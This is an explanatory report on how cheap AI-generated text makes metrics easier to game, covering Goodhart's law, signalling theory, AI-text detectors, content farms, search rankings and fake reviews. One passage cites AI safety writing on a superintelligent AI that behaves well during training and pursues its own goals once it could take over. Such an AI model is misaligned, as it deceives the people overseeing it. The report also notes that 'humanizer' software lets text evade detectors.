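# How cheap AI-generated content makes human-designed metrics easier to game

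## Why metrics get gamed, and what cheap text changes

Search engines, shops, universities, funding agencies and employers all have to choose between things they cannot inspect closely. An employer with 300 applicants for one job will not get to know them all, and no one at a search company has read every page it ranks. So these organizations rely on metrics (or proxies), which are measurable things that people use in place of the quality they care about. A star rating stands in for how good a product is, a citation count for how much a paper mattered, and a careful cover letter for how keen and able an applicant is. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reserves the word "metric" for measures that somebody uses to make decisions. Using a measure this way gives other people a reason to try to change it.

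Gaming a metric means raising it without raising the quality it stands for, and the practice is much older than AI. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that when British hospitals had to see emergency patients within four hours, some kept patients queuing in ambulances until managers were sure of meeting the limit. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* recounts that some also put trolleys in hallways and relabelled them as beds.

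Gaming a metric used to be limited mostly by the effort it took. Many of the signs that institutions rely on are written, such as reviews, articles, research papers, grant proposals and letters. Faking a thousand of them took a thousand times as many hours as faking one, or a lot of hired help. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, produce text for very little money, but they have not lowered the cost of good products or sound research nearly as much.

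### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the money supply, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. According to Goodhart's own account, which a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The remark was half-joking and had no deeper analysis behind it. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart says it is now better known than hundreds of more serious articles.

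Most people know a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay *‘Improving ratings’*, about the auditing of British universities. This version omits a point that Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, that a regularity can be real but depend on the institutions in place when somebody collected the data. A long, thoughtful cover letter could be good evidence of a keen applicant when such letters took an evening to write.

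The one name covers several mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant separate four. (The basketball examples come from MIRI's *New paper* (2018), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, announced their work.)

In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who was 6'3" at the time. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount, an item that scores 4 points above average has an expected quality only 2 points above average.

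Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails far outside it. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart is a mistake about what causes what. Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller makes this mistake, because height affects how well people play but playing doesn't make them taller. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people with their own goals learn what the metric is and arrange to score well on it, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

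Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls the regressional kind the most benign, because the option with the highest score is still the best bet even if it disappoints. Picking the top scorer can fail badly against adversaries, since they are trying to reach the top of the list. They only need to control the few places that people look at. Garrabrant considers this adversarial kind the main mechanism behind the original law and offers little defense beyond keeping the metric secret, which is hard to do with a star rating.

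Spam pages, fake reviews, purchased authorship and mass-produced applications are mostly adversarial, but adversarial behavior can be legal. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which legally timed maintenance at its power plants to move prices in electricity markets that used a known pricing formula. The paper also describes failures without ill will, in which many parties each change a system slightly and together change it so much that the old relationships no longer hold. If every honest applicant uses an LLM to tidy up a letter, readers can no longer use tidiness to tell applicants apart.

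Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly untrue) story that the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras, and the country ended up with more of them than before. According to a strong version of Goodhart's law, pushing any proxy far enough leaves the real goal worse off than if nobody had optimized at all.

### Why a sign has to cost something

Goodhart's law describes how signs stop working. The standard explanation of why they worked in the first place comes from the economist Michael Spence.

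Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them. The employer sees only what applicants present. Spence calls the parts applicants can change signals, and counts money, time and mental strain as costs of changing them. A signal can separate good applicants from weak ones only if it costs the weak ones more. If it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice about it and the employer learns nothing.

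Suppose a reward is worth 4 hours of work and, for simplicity, that everyone who applies gets it. A good applicant, who already knows the subject, needs 2 hours to write the application. A weak one needs 6 hours to write something equally convincing. The good applicant gains 2 hours by applying, while the weak one would lose 2 hours and so doesn't apply. Applying therefore shows that an applicant is good, even if the reader barely skims the application. If an LLM cuts the writing time to 0.1 hours for both, each gains 3.9 hours by applying. Both apply, and the reader can no longer tell from the text which applicant is good.

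The reader can sometimes solve this by asking for more, and Spence's example shows when. One group of workers has productivity 1 and the other has productivity 2. A quantity *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everybody else. The less productive workers skip the education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, so *y\** must exceed 1. The more productive workers get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly.

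If some invention made education twenty times cheaper for both groups, the same calculation would give a range of 20 to 40, and the employer could restore the sorting by demanding twenty times as much. But if the invention also made each unit cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them, because any requirement worth meeting for the able workers would also be worth meeting for the others. Asking for longer proposals has the same problem when everyone has access to the same model.

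Losing a signal can leave people better off. In Spence's example, if the groups are equally large and nobody signals, everyone earns the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive keep between 1 and 1.5 after the cost of their education. Both groups would be better off without it. But losing the signal also means losing the sorting, and how much that matters depends on the prize. It matters a lot if the prize is a research grant that only some applicants could use well. Economists have since measured the loss for cover letters on a freelance job market.

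### When gaming pays, and what volume does to a filter

Someone gaming a metric usually faces a gamble in which most attempts fail and a few pass, whereas Spence's applicants either meet the standard or don't. An attempt is worth making when the gain from passing, multiplied by the chance of passing, exceeds the cost of the attempt.

Suppose an attempt to game a metric has a 5% chance of gaining $50, so it is worth $2.50 on average. If each attempt costs $10 because a person has to write something plausible, the gamer loses an average of $7.50 per attempt and will stop. If each attempt costs 10 cents, the gamer makes an average of $2.40, and a thousand attempts cost $100 and bring in about $2,500. Gaming becomes profitable even though the gamer is no more skilled and the filter is no worse.

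The same arithmetic shows how low the defender must push the chance of passing. At $10 an attempt, gaming becomes unprofitable once that chance falls below 20%. At 10 cents, it has to fall below 0.2%. Penalties could help: a $5 fine on each failed attempt would add $4.75 to the average cost and make the scheme lose money. But a fine works only if there is someone to collect it from. Spence's model is about senders who appear too rarely to care about their reputation, and an account opened for a single fake review is an extreme case.

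When gamed content becomes easier to produce, there will be more of it, and more will get past a filter even if the filter's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a filter passes every genuine item and catches 95% of gamed ones. With 1,000 genuine items and 100 gamed ones, five gamed items get through and make up about 0.5% of what readers see. With the same 1,000 genuine items and 10,000 gamed ones, 500 get through and make up a third of what readers see. The filter would have to catch 99.95% of gamed items to bring the number back down to five.

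The obvious response, a stricter filter, harms honest senders. Suppose it catches 99% of the 10,000 gamed items but also rejects 10% of the 1,000 genuine ones. Readers now see 900 genuine items and 100 gamed ones, which is a big improvement for them, but 100 honest people have lost their place through no fault of their own.

False alarms do the most harm to trust where gaming is rare. Suppose a filter catches 95% of gamed items and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. Among 1,000 genuine and 10,000 gamed items, it flags about 10 genuine ones and 9,500 gamed ones, so nearly all its flags are correct. Among 1,000 genuine and 10 gamed items, it still flags about 10 genuine ones but only 9 or 10 gamed ones, so about half its flags are wrong.

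### How AI-text detectors work, and how they err

Most figures for how much machine-written text is in a set of reviews or papers come from AI-text detectors, classifiers that estimate whether a machine wrote a given text. The detectors' errors carry over into those figures.

Developers train some detectors on many texts labeled "human" or "AI" until they can reliably separate the two. Pangram, a commercial detector that appears throughout this literature, works this way. Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and AI-written text tends to use the probable ones, so these detectors flag text with unusually few improbable words. A newer method is to ask a leading LLM whether a text is AI-written, instead of using specialized software.

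That last method used to work poorly and now works very well. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. On 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human-written, Pangram raised no false alarms and Gemini raised one. (One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs.) The defender also pays per item. Checking 1,000 documents costs $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

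False alarm rates were somewhat higher on news articles published after the models' release, between 0.5% and 5% assuming Pangram's "human" verdicts are correct, though newer models may have written some of those articles. Detecting human writing that an LLM has polished is a bigger problem. On a smaller sample, the best model detected AI involvement in 81% of such texts, and one of the trained detectors did so in only 48%. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether these texts should count as AI writing. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through an LLM, but in one of their test sets the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words.

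A detector's false-positive rate depends on what counts as AI text, which probably explains why some papers are much more pessimistic than others. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) finds high false-positive rates even for Pangram, particularly when "AI text" is defined by something other than where the text came from. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both had very low false-positive rates on application essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counted. Also counting "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's rate by an order of magnitude. Rates also vary between detectors. Of the seven in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Originality.ai stood out for catching more AI text but also for wrongly flagging more human text.

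None of the writers in those tests were trying to evade detection. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of published papers and on versions that an LLM had rewritten to varying degrees. Neither detector flagged any of the originals from 2013–2015. When the LLM had only reworked the prose, they flagged between 38% and 80% of the rewrites, depending on the detector and the period. After the rewrites were run through a "humanizer", software that people buy to evade detectors, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%.

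So an honest author who asks an LLM to improve clumsy English is more likely to be flagged than a cheat who also pays for a humanizer. The gap is enormous, but the exact numbers deserve some caution. The prompt asked for a real rewrite, which goes beyond fixing grammar, the study used an older version of Pangram and only one humanizer, and nobody checked whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning.

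Researchers can correct estimates of how much text is AI-generated by accounting for the detector's known error rates. If a detector catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text, it will flag 2% of a collection that contains no AI text. When it flags 3% of a collection, the true share is (3 − 2) / (80 − 2), or about 1.3%, less than half the raw figure. When it flags 50%, the true share is about 62%, so the raw figure is too low.

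*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a much more elaborate version of this to web pages, using both a trained classifier and a predictability detector. It measures their false-alarm rates on pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text, so nearly every flag is a mistake. False-alarm rates vary a good deal. Detectors do worst on short texts, and the predictability detector caught only about 15% of the non-English AI text in a test set. A figure based on raw flags from short or non-English texts therefore deserves less weight than a corrected one. Misses are harder to measure than false alarms, because no archive exists of texts whose authors secretly used a humanizer.

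Even a perfect detector would only establish who wrote the words, not whether the product is any good or the experiment happened. Many people use AI to write honest text, and many game metrics without it, so the share of AI text is at best a rough guide to how much gaming is going on. A detector's result is also a poor basis for judging individuals. In October 2026, days after awarding the Caine Prize for African Writing, the organisers put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The writer denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

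### People with tools, and AI systems with goals

A person who asks an LLM for fifty product reviews is using it as a tool. The person wants the sales, chooses which metric to game, and posts the reviews. An agentic model is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions along the way. The line between the two can blur, as when someone tells an agentic model to apply for every job on a website. The model would decide how to apply, but the person would still be the one who wants a job.

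AI safety researchers who write about Goodhart's law often have agentic systems in mind. The most dramatic example of adversarial Goodhart in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is a superintelligent AI that does what people want during training, while it is too weak to take over, and pursues its own goals afterwards. Manheim's post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes the risk of AI systems acting on the world with a faulty model of cause and effect, and suggests that systems which only answer questions would avoid the problem. In both, the AI system does the optimizing, but when a paper mill (a business that produces research papers to order and sells authorship) uses an LLM, the business is the optimizer.

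Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more when more power goes into optimizing the proxy, and a cheap tool used by millions of people adds a great deal of that power. Some people hold that optimization for a proxy could do catastrophic damage even if no AI system ever pursues a goal of its own. Many people already use LLMs to optimize for proxies in search results, reviews, papers, citations and applications, and researchers have measured some of the effects. The question is whether these effects are an early or small-scale example of that kind of failure, or a harmful nuisance of a different kind.

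## Search rankings and AI-written web articles

Search engines cannot measure the quality of a page directly, so they rank billions of pages using signals they can observe, such as the words on a page, links from other sites, the domain's reputation, and how often people click on the page in search results. A high ranking brings visitors and revenue, so site owners have tried to improve these signals for about as long as search engines have existed. This is called search engine optimization (SEO), and much of it is harmless, like giving a page a clear title.

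Links should be harder to fake than text because they come from other people. PageRank, the measure behind Google's early success, scores each page by the share of time a reader would spend there if they followed links at random. As Visokay and colleagues explain, a link therefore counts for more when it comes from a site that many others link to.

But people can manufacture links too. In the original version of PageRank, the random reader follows a link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page that nobody links to is reached only by these jumps, so its score is 0.15 times the average. If someone creates 100 such pages and has each link only to one target page, the target's score is 0.15 + 100 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 12.9 times the average, even if no human reads the other 100 pages. Search engines have long tried to discount links like these, so the trick is harder now than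 the arithmetic suggests.

In an early 2023 essay, later republished in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a ring of fake websites that claimed the TV star Mayim Bialek was selling CBD gummies. Some were still up eleven months after Bialek denied it. Marcus argued that such rings earn money from advertisements and can fool search engines by linking to one another. People used to write these pages by hand, but Marcus expected LLMs to take over the work.

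### How a content farm makes money

A content farm mass-produces web pages to win search traffic and advertising money. It finds phrases that people search for, publishes a page for each, and shows ads on the pages through a service such as Google's AdSense. Most pages earn very little, so the farm needs a lot of them.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found 18 mostly machine-written sites that shared one AdSense account. Each site covers a narrow topic, such as eggs, and credits every article to a single made-up author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites have over 290,000 posts. Even at $10 an article, a very low rate, paying human writers would have cost over $2.9 million.

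Another 32 sites, all nearly identical, carried no ads. They linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to boost their search rankings. The 32 sites seem to exist to sell links, with generic articles about jewelry or science as filler.

An LLM removes most of the work of writing, but a new domain still has no reputation and no links from other sites, and a search engine doesn't have to include it in its index (the collection of pages it can show). One way around this is to use an old domain, which may still have links that people made when the site deserved them. Of the 2,470 mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing, 1,669 already had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. About a third of those had been unused or dormant, compared with about 6% of other sites. CGS.org used to belong to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies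 and later hosted blog posts on topics ranging from weather to tattoos.

Many of the sites full of AI text in the sample belong to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, that want people to book an appointment, so not all of them are content farms. But only 3.1% of the AI-written sites had subscription or donation links, compared with 8.6% of the others, which suggests that their owners care less about keeping readers and rely on people who visit once.

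### How much of the web is machine-written

Published estimates range from 10% to 50%, mostly because they count different things.

The highest estimate of the share of new web articles that are AI-generated comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that sells help with search rankings. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) averages the results of three detectors on articles from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The share that was mostly AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025. It has barely changed since, and was 49.9% a year later. An earlier version, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used one detector with more false alarms, and its figures were about 3 percentage points higher.

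Graphite kept only pages whose code labels them as articles. Publishers add these labels largely for search engines, so the sample probably leans toward sites that want search traffic. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* points out that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, and people presumably write most of the content on those sites. Both problems would make the AI share look too high.

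*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) found that about 35% of new websites of all kinds were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The researchers, from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford, took the oldest saved copy of each sampled page and ran its longest paragraph through Pangram, an AI-text detector.

The lowest figure is from the Pew Research Center. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026, but that sample includes pages written before ChatGPT's release. Among pages dated after the release, the share was 35%, the same as in the study of new websites, although Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.

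| Study | What it counts | Sample | Detector | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | 55,400 articles | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 50% (early 2026) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive | Pangram | 35% (mid-2025) |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, in any language | 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% (August 2026) |
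| He and Govindan | Whole English sites that are mostly AI text | 117,069 sites from Common Crawl | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | 21% (early 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | 10,000 pages per crawl from Common Crawl | Open Pangram | 10% (July 2026) |

Pew's figure was 10%, while Visokay and colleagues found 24% a month later. The age of the pages can't explain the gap, because both studies counted old pages. They also used the same archive and the same main detector. The gap is even bigger for English-only pages, where the second study's figure is 33%. The methods probably explain part of it. Pew gave the detector all the text on a page, including menus, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of it. Visokay and colleagues also corrected for AI text that the detectors miss. It's hard to say how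 much each difference matters, but the true figure for English pages is probably well above 10%.

AI text is also less common on well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by PageRank and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least central. A search engine that gives weight to links will therefore tend to show people a smaller share of AI text than the web contains.

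Dolezal and colleagues had people fact-check claims from their sample and found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month and the rate of false claims. But they had only 33 months to compare, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They did find that AI websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning, by their measure, than other websites were.

### Whether AI-written articles rank

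In June 2025 Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search phrases. According to Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, a detector classified 14% of the articles in those results as AI-generated, but only 7% of those in first place. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles, so the true shares were probably nearer 10% overall and 3% in first place.

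Search results include many articles from before ChatGPT, so the gap between the 14% and the half of new articles that are AI-generated doesn't show that Google filters out most AI articles. A fair comparison would use articles of the same age. Graphite also compared pairs of articles for the same search phrase, one AI and one human. The human articles ranked higher far too consistently for chance, but they may have been on older and better-known sites.

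Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools including the AI detector it used, found a smaller difference. *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) covers about 150,000 pages from Google's top ten results in June 2026. Pages with at least 80% AI text made up 8.4% of first-place results and 11.7% of tenth-place results. In a separate sample, Google had indexed 49% of the pages with the least AI text and 40% of those with the most. The pages with less AI text also appeared in search results two to three times as often.

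A year earlier, Ahrefs had studied 600,000 pages and found a correlation of 0.011 between AI text and ranking position, which is practically zero. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Results Still Rank Heavily AI-Flagged Pages* points out that the two studies used different samples and went to different depths in the results, so they don't show that Google changed. Their findings may also be compatible. In the 2026 data, pages in first place averaged 27.1% AI text and pages in tenth place averaged 30.9%. A difference that small among pages that vary so much would also give a correlation close to zero.

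Law thinks Google ranks AI pages lower because they tend to be worse. This is plausible, but Ahrefs didn't measure quality, and Law acknowledges that sites that rely on AI may just be newer or have less authority.

Bing seems to do less than Google to keep such pages low in its rankings. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing. In 44% of them, at least one top-ten result came from a mostly AI-written site. Those sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites.

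### The test with 2,000 articles

All of these studies look at pages that other people chose to publish, but SE Ranking, another company that sells SEO software, published its own as an experiment. *How AI-generated content performs in search* (Khromova, 2026) reports that the company bought 20 new domains in different niches and in November 2024 put 100 unedited articles on each, written by its own AI tool. The articles answered how-to questions that few people search for, so there was little competition. The sites had no images, internal links or links from other sites.

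The AI-written articles did surprisingly well at first. Google indexed 71% of them within 36 days, and about 28% of the pages were in the top 100 results for some search. About three months after publication, that share had fallen to 3%. Most of the pages stayed in the index, but hardly anyone saw them. Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search* reports that Google was especially strict about sensitive subjects. After 16 months it had indexed only 9 of the 100 finance articles and 14 of the 100 health articles.

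In 16 months the 2,000 articles got 1,381 clicks, less than one each. At 5 cents of advertising revenue per click, they would have earned $69, less than the $200 a year that 20 domain names would cost at $10 each. The project would have lost money even though the writing was nearly free.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that it had no comparison group of human-written articles. A hundred articles by a competent person, on a new domain with no links, might have sunk in the rankings the same way. The test is therefore better evidence of how much reputation matters than of whether Google can recognize AI text.

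SE Ranking's other experiment supports the same conclusion. The company drafted six articles with the same AI tool, had staff revise them, and published them on its own established blog. They got about 2,400 clicks in roughly a year, an average of 400 each, and three were in Google's top ten in July 2025. The average isn't typical, because one article brought in 70% of the clicks and another got only five clicks. Either the editing or the established domain could explain the results, but being largely AI-written didn't stop these articles from ranking.

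### Google's rule against scaled content abuse

Google allows AI writing. It has said since 2023 that it rewards quality however a page was made, but that automation is spam when someone uses it "with the primary purpose of manipulating ranking in search results". In March 2024 it banned "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings when they do little for users. The rule applies whether a person or a machine wrote the pages. Google also banned "expired domain abuse" that month, which means buying old domains for their reputation and filling them with content of little value.

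Google enforces these rules with automated systems and manual penalties, and a site that breaks them can rank lower or disappear from the results. In April 2024, Google said its recent changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, a figure that only Google can check.

The rule depends on why the pages were made, which a search engine can't observe any better than it can observe quality. It has to infer the purpose from signs such as the number of pages and how much they repeat one another. A company with 500 useful help pages could look a bit like a content farm. Publishing slowly could also help a real content farm avoid notice.

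The outside evidence on enforcement is mixed. SEO specialists have collected many examples of sites that published AI articles in bulk, gained a lot of traffic and lost it a few months later, a pattern they call "Mount AI" after the shape of the traffic graph. Law found no such drop, on average, for heavily AI-written pages over two periods of about six months. But Law sampled only pages that were still live, so the sample would miss sites that their owners took down after a penalty.

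Google's August 2025 spam update seems to have helped the sites in SE Ranking's test. Half of the 20 sites had a two-week jump in how often they appeared in search results, and the share of the test's pages in the top 100 was later 20%, up from 3%. The update may have removed worse pages that had ranked above them. The test's 2,000 unedited articles, published to see whether they would rank, are close to what the rule describes, but most were still in Google's index after 16 months.

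### Why the share of AI articles stopped rising

Graphite attributes the plateau to publishers finding out that AI articles don't do well in search. The collapse in SE Ranking's test and the low share of AI articles in first place are consistent with this. If Graphite is right, the ranking system held up against large amounts of cheap text because it also relied on signals that the text couldn't provide.

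But when an article costs a few cents, even a small chance of ranking can make it worth publishing, so poor rankings alone may not explain why publishers stopped adding more. A simpler possible explanation is that most publishers who wanted to use LLMs were already using them by early 2025.

The other possible explanation is that AI writing kept spreading but detectors stopped catching it, because people edit it or newer models write differently. In September 2026, for example, He and Govindan built 67 sites with the latest version of the website builder Wix, and their system, which relies on the free detector Binoculars, caught none of them. It caught all of them when they switched to Pangram, but checking 100,000 sites that way would cost over $100,000 instead of about $300. Their estimate peaked at 25% in the first half of 2025 and then fell, probably because Binoculars was missing more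 of the AI writing.

Graphite's detectors did better, missing on average less than 2% of test articles, some of which were written by models released in 2026. But Graphite's test articles came straight from the models. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tried Pangram and GPTZero on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-generated, and each detector judged about 30% of the articles to be human-written. Some of those articles may have been written by people. If none were, and if detectors miss as much elsewhere, the true share of AI articles would be about 70% where Graphite finds 50%.

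Undetected AI text is a better reason to doubt the 50% figure than to doubt the plateau. A detector that always misses 30% of AI articles gives a figure that is too low but still rises when the real one does. To produce a plateau, the share of AI articles missed would have had to grow just fast enough to offset the real increase for five quarters in a row, which seems unlikely.

The plateau may also apply only to articles. Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. If AI's share of every kind of new page had stopped rising in early 2025, its share of all pages should have grown more and more slowly from then on. Perhaps the growth has moved to shops and local businesses, whose pages Graphite doesn't count.

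Edited AI text that ranks well isn't always gaming. Ahrefs estimates that 45% of the pages in Google's top three results contain at least 20% AI text, but that figure doesn't distinguish writers who used an LLM to save time from those who used one to make a worse page rank well.

### Getting cited by AI answer engines

People increasingly use AI answer engines, such as ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results. These read several web pages, write one answer and cite their sources. Being cited has become a goal of its own, and marketers call the work "generative engine optimization". It benefits companies that sell products more than content farms, which earn nothing from a reader who gets the answer without visiting their pages. A mattress company, for example, gains if the answer recommends its mattress. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands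 that publish AI-generated lists of the "best" products in which they rank themselves first.

Graphite asked ChatGPT and Perplexity about 1,000 questions in 2025 and found that 18% of the articles they cited were AI-generated, slightly more than in Google's results. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four answer engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the 19,154 cited sources whose text they could collect, about 16% were AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Google's Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The two studies used different detectors and asked about different subjects, so ChatGPT's lower figure in the second study doesn't show that it improved.

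Reputation gives some protection here too. The 25 most-cited domains, led by Wikipedia and including many government sites, received 24% of all citations but supplied only 3% of the AI-generated sources. But the engines also draw on pages far down the search rankings, and they cited 59% of the domains only once. A page that few people would see on the third page of Google's results can become one of about nine sources for a confident answer.

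The studies show that answer engines often rely on machine-written pages, so a company that wants to plant one has a realistic chance of getting it cited. Neither study shows that anyone wrote these pages in order to be cited, or that the pages caused wrong answers. SE Ranking's edited drafts were on an ordinary company blog, and AI Overviews cited four of the six.

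## Product and app reviews

A mattress company that wants answer engines to recommend it also wants good reviews, since many people read them just before they buy. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, cites studies in which reviews weighed heavily in the decisions of about 70% of consumers.

Shoppers see a product's average rating and number of reviews, and some read a few of the reviews. Shops and app stores tend to rank products partly by how well they sell, so a product that gains some sales from good reviews moves up the list, where more people see and buy it. A seller who fakes the first twenty reviews may therefore gain many real sales and real reviews.

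### What a bought review costs

Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, describe how the market for fake reviews works on Amazon. Sellers set up private groups on sites such as Facebook and Telegram and invite members to buy a product and leave a five-star review. The seller then refunds the full price and sometimes pays a bit extra. Because the purchase is real, the review can carry a "Verified Purchase" badge. Osborne also describes websites that sell fake reviews and coordinate people or bots to post them.

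The refunds make these reviews expensive, and the sellers who buy them mainly offer products that cost about $15 to $40. The expense also helps explain why Amazon sellers rarely buy one-star reviews for their competitors. In a market with dozens of sellers, one who pays to hurt a rival gains only a small share of the sales the rival loses.

An LLM lowers only the writing cost of a fake review. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $8 to make and ship, and Amazon keeps $5 of each sale. A seller who refunds the reviewer's purchase loses $13, and paying the reviewer $5 to write the review brings the cost to $18. If an LLM does the writing and the reviewer accepts $1, the cost falls to $14, a reduction of only 22%.

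LLMs cut the cost of fake reviews more where anyone with an account can post, as on a map listing for a plumber. Nobody has to buy anything there, so writing was a bigger part of the cost. An LLM can also word fifty reviews differently, so copied sentences no longer give them away. But the faker still needs accounts with histories that look like a real person's, and an LLM doesn't supply those.

### What fake reviews do to sales

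UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* summarizes a 2025 working paper by Ashvin Gandhi, Brett Hollenbeck and Zhijian Li. They found 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for fake reviews in private Facebook groups and tracked the ratings, sales ranks, prices and advertising of those products and their close competitors. The sellers who bought reviews raised their prices and still sold 27.2% more units on average. Honest competitors sold 4.4% fewer and cut their prices.

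The researchers estimate that bad purchases cancel out everything shoppers gain from lower prices on honest products. People were also very poor at telling which products had fake reviews. They were suspicious of five-star ratings, which are a weak sign of manipulation, and paid little attention to the number of reviews, which is one of the best signs that a rating is credible. They thought they could spot fakes by the wording, but reading the reviews didn't make them more accurate. If shoppers already can't recognize fakes that people wrote, better wording from an LLM may not fool many more of them.

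Fake reviews hurt honest sellers mainly by making buyers distrust high ratings. A very good product with a very high rating looks suspicious, so its seller has to charge less to compete with worse products. Spence's model predicts this effect when a signal no longer separates good products from bad ones.

Amazon removes fake reviews, but in the researchers' model, removing them quietly hurts a platform's revenue most in the short run. The platform loses the extra sales the fake reviews brought in, and shoppers don't trust the ratings any more than before because they don't notice the removals. A platform would profit most by convincing the public that it polices fake reviews heavily while removing only enough of them to be believed. The model shows that a platform has this incentive, but not that Amazon acts on it.

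Even negative fake reviews can raise an app's rank. In *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) analyzed 58 million reviews of 40,570 apps that reached the top 1,500 in China's App Store between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple had filtered out about 10% of the reviews, and the researchers judged 86% of those to be manipulated. When an app's fake five-star reviews doubled, its rank improved by 11.1% (about 82 places) within a week, compared with 9.2% (about 68 places) when its fake one-star reviews doubled.

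The researchers think this is because fake praise reads a lot like real praise, while fake complaints are easier to recognize. Readers may dismiss the complaints, but the extra reviews still make the app more visible. The effects were weaker for paid apps, for apps other than games and for apps from large developers. After about a month the effect turned negative as Apple found and removed the fakes, and the distortion could take up to six months to disappear.

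These are associations, and an app already rising in the rankings could attract both fake praise from its developer and attacks from its rivals, which might partly explain the one-star result. The study was also limited to the fakes that Apple caught. But if the number of reviews matters that much, cheap LLM text could raise an app's rank without convincing anyone who reads it.

Both studies measure the effect of fake reviews in general, without isolating AI-written ones. The App Store data are from three years before ChatGPT, and the researchers in the Amazon study chose products based on what sellers asked for on Facebook, regardless of how reviewers wrote the text.

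### How many reviews are AI-written

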